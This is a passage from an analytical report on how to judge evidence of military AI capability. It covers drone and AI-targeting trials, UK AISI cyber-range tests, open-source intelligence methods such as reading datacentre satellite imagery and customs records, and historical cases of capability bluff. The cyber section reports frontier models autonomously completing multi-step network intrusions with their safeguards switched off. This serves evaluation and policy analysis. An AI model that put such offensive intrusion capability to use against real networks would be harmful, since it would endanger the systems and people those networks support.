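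In October an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a single YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres (*F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, from ExecutiveGov). This test is more interesting as a result for autonomy, but it involved only one pilot and one drone, far fewer than a battle with dozens of each.

A July exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada came closer to military routine. Airmen refuelled the aircraft, loaded them with inert missiles and relaunched them, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre watched, so the conditions depended less on the manufacturer. But MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* identifies the operators as the Experimental Operations Unit,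 whose job is to work out how to use these drones. The exercise therefore does not show that an ordinary squadron could do the same.

Boeing's MQ-28 flew with F-35s and other crewed aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise in June. The performance details in AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* come mostly from Boeing, whose defence chief called the aircraft "combat capable".

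The US Air Force's fighter drones have only now reached a large exercise, Emerald Flag. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it as a completely new chance to test them with crewed aircraft. Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part, according to *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida* (UA.News). The Air Force wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032, so these four are less than 1 percent of the planned force.

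American tests of smaller drones have included more resistance. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit took long-range attack drones to Alaska to test whether they could find and hit targets while their navigation and communications were under attack. Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025) presents the trial as evidence of the pitfalls of fielding American drones. Only two of the four suppliers came, and the other two were Ukrainian companies already flying their drones in the war.

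Three months later, drone teams from four American services met in Florida for a five-day "Drone Crucible". Their tasks included hitting a convoy moving at over 40 miles per hour and a target more than seven miles away. Task & Purpose's *No clear winner in military's first 'drone crucible'* reports that the organisers had planned a competition but found a "significant disparity between service maturity". The teams included Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, so the average unit would probably have done worse.

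### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence on small AI-guided drones, because crews there use them every week against an enemy that jams signals and changes its methods. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

This estimate did not come from a controlled trial. Units may give the better drones to their best pilots or use them where the jamming is worst, and either would distort the comparison. The gain applies mainly to the last part of the flight.

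Wartime claims need checking even when the attack itself certainly happened. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian bomber bases, and said that AI guided some of them after they lost their signal. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, but American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit, of which about 10 were destroyed. Neither count separates aircraft hit by AI-guided drones from those hit by drones that pilots flew all the way, so the raid is strong evidence that cheap drones are effective but weak evidence that AI made them more so.

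Russia has also fielded drones with AI guidance, so even a fivefold gain in accuracy has not produced a decisive shift. A side without such guidance would still be much worse off.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran is the largest known use of AI in targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports about 1,000 targets on the first day and a total of 13,000 after a month. The Trump administration gave a lower total of 11,000 after about a month. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, which is consistent with both totals.

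It is much harder to tell how much of this speed came from Palantir's Maven software. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss its performance with Newsmax's reporters. But Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in a March interview that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. He said one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* replayed the interview.

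If so, each planner handles targets more than a thousand times as fast as in 2003. That is hard to believe as a measure of the whole job, because it probably leaves out the people who collected the intelligence, maintained the target lists and checked the results. Sankar also has a commercial interest in the claim, since his company sells the software.

Nobody has published the most useful figures, such as how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong and how many of those the operators caught. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, finds that the degree of human oversight remains unclear. In one error that is known in some detail, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. UN and Iranian officials put it at 168 or more, according to *Deadly Iran school strike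 casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

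Fast targeting has not won the war. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran is still attacking American forces and oil tankers. In July, the American commander in the region said his list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited by O'Connor. Choosing targets faster helps little once few are left. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

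The campaign is strong evidence that a large force can use AI in targeting for months. It is weaker evidence about a war with China, because China is far better able than Iran to attack the satellites, networks and datacentres that Maven depends on.

### How the PLA read the war

A commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, said on 23 April 2026 that armed forces had for the first time used AI throughout an operation, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results. According to Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, the newspaper called this a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, especially for tracking enemy forces and predicting their actions.

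The commentary appeared eight weeks into the war, when the number of strikes was known but not the outcome. Some Chinese researchers were more careful. In an article described by Breaking Defense, Kuang Lasheng of the PLA's Academy of Military Science attributed the American speed to years of spying and rehearsal before the war, and warned that algorithms achieve little with outdated information. Events at Minab seem to support his warning. In May a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI's growing role in targeting makes commercial datacentres targets too.

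Most of these writers held similar views before the war, so their articles are better evidence of what the PLA already wanted than of a change of mind. Breaking Defense also cautions that the articles do not prove any change in doctrine or purchases. Advertisements from PLA units seeking a system like Maven would be stronger evidence. Even so, the Chinese response shows a drawback of using a new capability in a smaller war, since the strongest rival can study it without having to fight.

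### Public tests of cyber capability

Cyber capability is unusual because a public body measures it directly and publishes the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks, called ranges, and has AI models attack them without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, though it averaged 22 steps across its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

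| Reported | Model | Range | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
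| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

Chance cannot explain the December results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no planted weakness, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 10,000 runs would cost a state less than $2 million.

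These tests are better evidence than a developer's own, because AISI sets the conditions and publishes the failures. But the models face little resistance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Because of a set-up error, the models also started further inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. In September the private evaluator Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

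A military attacker also needs to disable particular networks at a particular time. Suppose a plan requires disabling 20 separate enemy networks on the same night, and each attack has an independent 90 percent chance of success. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A spy can tolerate more failures, and getting into 18 of the 20 networks would be a very good result.

Range results measure what a model can do, but the military balance depends on what one state can do that its rival cannot prevent. The rival may use a similar model to find and fix its own weaknesses first. AISI's scores also cannot show whether an intelligence agency is already using such a model.

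## Open-source methods for observing a military AI build-up

Most public estimates of a military AI build-up come from open-source intelligence, which is analysis of public or commercially available information such as satellite images and procurement notices. Analysts rely on it because armed forces rarely give foreigners the kind of access that AI developers give the UK AI Security Institute, which can test their models directly to measure cyber capability.

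### Satellite images

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, so a large datacentre is easier to measure from space than most buildings. Analysts at Epoch AI usually learn of a site from an announcement or a news report, then search free, low-resolution images for freshly cleared land. Next they buy sharper images and look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* advises that a huge building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

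Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the power available to the computers, known as IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, and the water flow listed in a permit was equivalent to about 212 MW.

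Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. That may be optimistic, because it tested its model partly on sites it had also used to tune the model. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

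Weapons factories are harder to measure than data centres because they have no external feature that indicates their output the way cooling towers indicate a data centre's computing capacity. An analyst can estimate a factory's output by multiplying its floor area by the output per square metre of a similar plant, and can look for new rail sidings or fuller car parks. But a factory that goes from one shift a day to three could triple its output without adding any floor area.

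### Huawei's datacentre at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how analysts can estimate compute from a photograph. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, started with the cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold no powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling.

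| Step | Result | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cooling equipment | 286 MW of IT power in four buildings | Satellite images and the cooling model |
| Allow for empty racks | 216 MW | Reported occupancy of about 76% across the wider Horinger area |
| Leave out the building not yet in use | 170 MW | Signs of operation at the other three |
| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Huawei's sales about four months before each building opened |
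| Convert to a common unit | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's published chip speeds |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes small signs of operation. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghosts because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades had moved in between. Cars were also parked outside one building. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open around 22 December 2026, three months after a local government announced a completion filing.

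Epoch AI checked the 286 MW power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. The substation pointed to 304 MW and the generators to 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. These checks support the power estimate but cannot confirm how many racks are full or which chips they hold. If every rack in the three working buildings were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

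Epoch AI inferred the chip type from dates. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that most of the 507,000 Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, while 653,000 of the 805,000 in 2025 were the faster 910C. A building that opened in mid-2025 could therefore contain both, and later ones probably contain only 910Cs. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, and a 910B about a third as fast, so

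105,000 × 0.76 + 8,000 × 0.33 ≈ 82,000,

which is close to the published 81,000. Dividing 170 MW by 81,000 gives about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e, including the power for the rest of the servers and the network.

A wrong assumption about the chips would change the estimate a great deal. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt, so an analyst who thought Huawei was using them would estimate about 200,000 H100e from the same 170 MW. If an official document instead gave the number of chips as 113,000 and the analyst assumed they were all 910Bs, the estimate would be too low, at about 38,000 H100e.

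Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI datacentre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times the central estimate. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's total, or less than a fifth with the mistaken Nvidia chips. The conclusion that Colossus 2 is far larger is therefore much more reliable than the figure of 81,000. This compares only two sites, though, and Horinger holds only about 11 percent of the 910Cs that Huawei has sold.

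Growth in power can also be a misleading measure of growth in compute. Epoch AI expects Horinger's IT power to double to 351 MW by early 2028, but its compute to rise by only 74 percent, to 141,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that power at that site will grow more slowly, by two-thirds from 237 to 395 MW by late 2028, but that compute will more than quadruple to 904,000 H100e because Google is installing much more efficient chips.

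### Permits and power records

Permits can reveal a datacentre before anyone builds it. American operators normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Analysts multiply the two to estimate the planned power supply, then check it against images of the site. This estimate can be too low if the operator chose to back up only part of the load, or too high if the plan has changed.

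Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* draws on hundreds of permits and other filings. It reports that Fermi America describes its Project Matador as under construction, but satellite images show no noticeable building work for months, because the company has no tenant and cannot raise the money. Images of xAI's two Colossus sites show nearly 60 gas turbines, and the power these generate would not appear in records of connections to the public grid.

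Analysts may soon have better figures for American datacentres, but they would still have nothing similar for China. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of every datacentre of 1 MW or more, with about 1,400 filers.

### Comparing two countries' trade records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice in customs records, as an export from one and an import into the other. Analysts choose a customs code, add up each side's records for the same period and compare the totals. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

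Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. A Chinese importer can declare a server with restricted American chips without breaking Chinese law, while the exporter in Malaysia has a reason to mislabel it. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) describes how Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers containing AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026. The paperwork listed them as computer parts, so they would not have appeared in Malaysia's figures for server exports.

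There are innocent explanations too:

- China attributes imports to the country where the goods were made. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a dealer in Hong Kong who sells them on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong.
- Goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter Malaysia's export figures.
- The two customs services may put the same machine under different codes.
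- Import values normally include freight and insurance and export values do not, but this usually adds only a few percent.
- A server that leaves in December and arrives in January falls into different years. Over two years this matters little.

Sales through Hong Kong or Singapore could explain a large part of the gap, and an analyst can test this by adding Malaysia's exports to both places. The customs code also covers ordinary servers with no AI chips. If the whole difference of $3.2 billion were smuggled AI servers at about $180,000 each, the average value in the June seizure, there would be about 17,700 servers. With eight H100-class chips in each, they would hold about 142,000 chips, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling into China through 2025. Even then, most of the smuggled chips must have travelled by other routes or under other codes.

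A third country's trade records can help analysts trace AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reports Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion of graphics processors in April 2025. Many of these may have stayed in Malaysia's new datacentres. To estimate how many went elsewhere, an analyst could compare the imports with the datacentres' capacity, estimated from satellite images, but the errors in both figures would be large.

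Court cases give firmer evidence of particular shipments, but it arrives late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an October 2026 indictment alleging that a California company used false end-user documents to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In this and similar cases, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards.

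### Procurement notices and investment plans

The usual method for procurement notices is to collect them, pick out those that concern AI and sort them by purpose, as CSET did in its study of PLA requests.

Picking out the right notices is hard because most notices have nothing to do with AI. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 notices do. A program that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest would produce 2,700 correct results and 1,940 false ones. More than two-fifths of its list would be wrong, so someone has to read the documents.

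In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures. According to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang exit, US scrutiny imperil US$3 billion in Chinese AI projects*, the reporters identified projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) designed around Nvidia chips subject to American export restrictions. The buyers included universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments.

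The review is good evidence that Chinese demand for Nvidia chips extends well beyond the big technology companies, but its total combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations, and includes buildings and power systems, so it does not measure chips in use. One site in Gansu was due to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of 2026, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. The documents also do not show how the chips in working installations reached China, and establishing military use would require separate evidence. The reporters looked for projects that named restricted chips, so the review misses buyers who did not name theirs.

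### Patents, papers and job advertisements

Patents and papers can reveal research long before there is a product to buy. Analysts search by subject and institution, count an invention filed in several countries only once, and trace who works with whom. For example, a cluster of papers on underwater magnetic sensors by a naval university and a superconductor laboratory would be worth following up.

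Patent offices in the United States and China normally publish applications 18 months after filing, but both countries can keep inventions with military uses secret, so the most important patents may never appear. Patent counts are also a poor measure of quality, since Chinese local governments long subsidised applications, which encouraged weak ones. Research papers come out faster, but their authors may hide a military connection. In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that some PLA scientists working abroad had given misleading names for their home institutions.

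Job advertisements show what skills an organisation is trying to acquire. Analysts collect them from recruitment sites, remove duplicates and record the employer, place, skills and any security clearance required. The combination of these details is usually more informative than the number of advertisements. If a contractor near a submarine base advertises for people who know both sonar and machine learning and hold a Top Secret clearance, it fairly clearly wants to apply machine learning to naval sonar. But a company may advertise before it has won the contract, leave a notice up after filling the post, or fail to find anyone, so the number of advertisements is a poor estimate of how many people it has hired.

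### Footage and wreckage

War produces physical evidence that analysts can study in published videos. They locate each video by matching its landmarks to satellite images, estimate its date, identify the weapon and remove repeated footage of the same event. The resulting count of losses is a minimum, because many losses are not filmed. The videos are a poor measure of a weapon's accuracy, since units prefer to publish their hits.

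Wreckage can reveal how many weapons a factory has made. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks. In the simplest version of the method, if the highest number among *k* examples is *m*, then

estimated production = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

If Ukrainian investigators recovered 20 drones of a new type, and the highest serial number was 6,300, the estimate of total production would be 6,300 + 6,300/20 − 1 = 6,614. The Allies used serial numbers to estimate that Germany built 327 tanks in August 1942. Conventional intelligence had suggested 1,550, and German records later showed 342. The method fails if the factory skips numbers or starts again from one, or if the recovered drones all come from an old batch.

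A weapon's components can also provide evidence of its AI capabilities. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module, which suggests that the drone can recognise targets by itself. The hardware alone does not show how often the software picks the right target.

### What remains out of sight

The most serious gap in open-source observation is software quality. Two drones with the same airframe and chip look identical in a photograph, even if one hits its target twice as often. Model weights are also nearly impossible to track from outside. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone could copy it for a military unit without any visible change at the datacentre.

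The user of a datacentre can be as hard to identify as its software. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to its competitor SpaceXAI, but an observer could not tell this from the building's roof. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs rules requiring suppliers to identify their customers to learn how China uses compute. Some capacity may have no user. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes China's AI computing power as overbuilt and underused.

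A classified unit may avoid all of these methods by buying through another agency, recruiting by word of mouth, publishing nothing and putting its computers in an ordinary building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that about 500 datacentres worldwide already had more than 10 MW of capacity, enough to host part of a cluster spread over several sites. It also reports that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, matching the performance of today's 100 MW cluster would take only about 24 MW in three years. The paper therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves from the factory onwards.

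### How coverage distorts trends

When analysts find more sites, their totals rise even if nobody has built anything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a database of 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and by 3 December it covered about 46 percent. Even if the world's AI compute had not grown in that time, the database's total would have tripled, and its total for China would have risen from zero.

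Dividing each total by the coverage at the time should correct for this, but the coverage is only an estimate. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for December is 30 to 79 percent, so the corrected world total could vary by a factor of more than two and a half. It is safer to measure growth by following the same sites from year to year and dating each new site by its opening rather than its discovery. Small sites will still be missing, and most of the sites in the database are American.

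Analysts can lose access to open sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was restricting foreign access to Chinese data partly in response to studies by American think tanks, including CSET. The PLA notices that CSET later used have also gone offline.

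When sources close, an analyst who counts public documents may report a decline during a build-up. For example, if an analyst finds 1,000 relevant documents one year, and the next year the real number grows by 20 percent but two-fifths of the sources close, the analyst will find 720, a fall of 28 percent. Counting only sources that were open in both years would avoid the error if the closures were random. They probably are not, because officials have the most reason to close the sources that reveal the most. The sources that stay open may then show little growth even if the hidden work is expanding quickly.

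## Hype, bluff and concealment

Even when sources stay public, most claims about military AI come from people who gain if others believe them. Their interests tend to bias the claims in predictable directions.

### Who gains from distortion

| Who makes the claim | Likely error about its own side | Likely error about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| State that wants to deter | Too strong | Varies |
| State that wants to surprise | Too weak | Varies |
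| Armed service that wants funds | Too weak | Too strong |
| Company that wants contracts or investors | Its products look too good | Too strong |
| Official who wants to show progress | Too strong | Too weak, if the policy aims to hold the rival back |

Statements about Huawei in 2025 show several of these interests. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Huawei one of the world's most formidable technology companies when he wanted permission to sell more chips in China. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told People's Daily that Americans exaggerated his company's achievements. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 805,000.

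Kessler had a reason to show that the controls were working, but the difference does not prove that he biased his estimate. He was describing what Huawei could manufacture, but Huawei could also ship chips it had assembled from stockpiled foreign parts.

### When to reveal a capability

A weapon can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it, but revealing it may make it ineffective. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that whether a state reveals a capability depends on how unique it is and how well the rival could respond to it.

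*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of states concealing and revealing their capabilities. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring then told Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover some of its tracking ability. In 1983, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, Washington released intercepted messages from their air defence forces to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways to listen, and changing procedures and codes would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

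One simple way to express the argument is that a state should reveal a capability if

D > c × u × W

where D is the political gain from revealing it, W is its military value in a war, c is the chance that the rival counters it after disclosure, and u is the share of its value that nothing else could replace. Suppose W is 100 and D is 20.

| Capability | c | u | Expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
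| Program that exploits a flaw in an air defence network | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 | Conceal |
| The same program, with many others in reserve | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | Reveal |
| Fleet of 100,000 drones | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16 | Reveal |

A rival that learns of a flaw in its network can often repair it within days. But if it learns only that the other side has an AI model that finds flaws, it still does not know which ones the model has found. A government can therefore reveal that it has such a model while keeping the flaws secret. Target-recognition software falls between these two cases, because an enemy that knew what the software looked for could disguise its vehicles, but the owner could then retrain the software.

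A rival that learns about 100,000 drones still has to buy interceptors and jammers to counter them, and causing this expense can be a reason to reveal the drones. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes disclosures that lead a competitor to spend money on defences against something it only partly understands. However, if all the drones rely on the same radio link, an enemy that learns the details may be able to jam the whole fleet.

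A state can often show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020) recommends this in *Article Review 145*, which discusses an article by Green and Long. The United States apparently did it with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them false details. Holmes also points out that a force cannot practise realistically with a weapon it keeps completely secret, so the weapon may disappoint in war.

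Public evidence will tend to reveal more about a rival's drones than about its cyber weapons. If a state displays software that an enemy could easily counter, it may have a replacement ready, or the software may not be worth hiding.

### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 of the Soviet Union's new Bison jet bombers. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. The forecasts then grew, according to an account by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Analysts estimated output from the factory's floor space and assumed that it worked two shifts, would become more efficient and would soon be joined by a second factory. They also assumed that Moscow wanted about 500 bombers, because American studies showed that the Soviets would need that many to destroy their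 likely targets.

CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), a joint intelligence estimate from March of that year, put current Soviet strength at about 40 Bisons and 35 propeller-driven Bears, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The analysts acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete and that they had relied partly on their own judgement of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. A policymaker who took the forecast as evidence of Soviet intentions would therefore have been relying partly on the analysts' assumptions about those intentions.

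CIA economists found the error by reading the bombers' tail numbers in photographs. The numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory therefore seemed to be building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. Air Force officers objected that the sample was too small. They also had an interest in the higher figure, which supported their case for more American bombers.

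American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bison bombers, according to C&E Museum's *Metz, France*. The White House used the photographs to refuse the Air Force extra bombers but kept their source secret, so the argument continued in Congress. The Soviet Union built only about 93 Bisons, according to MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison*.

A popular story blames a Soviet trick at the air display. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says the same ten bombers flew past six times, but Kaplan treats the repeated passes as later, unconfirmed speculation. The Soviets may have flown every Bison they had, in which case the Americans misled themselves by doubling the count.

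### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the first satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence dropped its forecasts of a large Soviet bomber force and began to predict large numbers of missiles. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500. The missile figures in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

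| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, March 1956: Bisons by mid-1959 | 400 | about 93 ever built |
| Air Force, late 1957: ICBMs in 1960 | 500 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, late 1957: ICBMs in 1960 | 100 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| CIA, early 1960: ICBMs by the end of 1960 | 36 | 2 |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but in those years the Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in service than the United States. When his son asked why he made this boast, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

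Many Americans also benefited from that belief. The Air Force wanted missiles of its own, and Democrats wanted to show that President Eisenhower had neglected the country's defences. Thomas Lanphier, who told a Democratic senator that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests, worked for the company that made America's Atlas ICBM. Eisenhower had much better information but could not use it in public without revealing the U-2 flights.

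American analysts could not see most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. Until January 1960, official estimates also described what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would. Politicians compared this upper limit with the number of missiles the United States planned to have.

Satellite photographs settled most of the dispute over the missile gap. The joint estimate of September 1961, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gave the Soviets only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence still thought there were about 50, partly because he thought Moscow's aggressive foreign policy implied a large force. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* concedes that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it, a conclusion the CIA had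 an interest in reaching.

The Army and Navy had come much closer to the truth. In 1960 they expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. Few people at the CIA or in the Air Force took the low figure seriously, because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. The head of naval intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. A source's motive can indicate which way its claims are likely to lean, but a biased claim may still be right.

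### Recent claims about AI

Military systems put on public display sometimes work badly. Russia drove the Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle, through Moscow in its May 2018 parade. The next month a Russian military researcher reported that operators testing it in Syria had lost contact with it 19 times, in two cases for up to an hour and a half. The uncrewed aircraft and submarines in Beijing's 2025 parade may work much better, but China has published no similar account of any failures.

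American companies have also promised more autonomy than they could deliver. Anduril presents its Lattice software as a way for one person to direct many autonomous machines. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats using Lattice had failed in a US Navy test. It also reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons. That is true, but its advertising rarely mentions them.

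Claims about Chinese hardware can mislead without being false. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that his company's 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models, but estimates eight or ten to one for training the most advanced models, so the same chips would replace only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's.

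The word "training" can cause similar confusion. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model, which could mean the main run or the cheaper work that follows. Cunningham concludes that the evidence does not show that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for the main run.

Accusations of hidden compute are harder to check. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s that it could not talk about because of export controls. He offered no evidence, and his company worked for DeepSeek's American competitors. DeepSeek's report that it used 2,048 chips for V3 is consistent with his claim, because that figure covers a single training run and Wang was describing the company's whole stock.

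Developers also withhold models from release, usually for commercial or safety reasons. A foreign government that judged American AI only by the models on sale in October 2026 would have missed Anthropic's three unreleased models.

### Testing a claim

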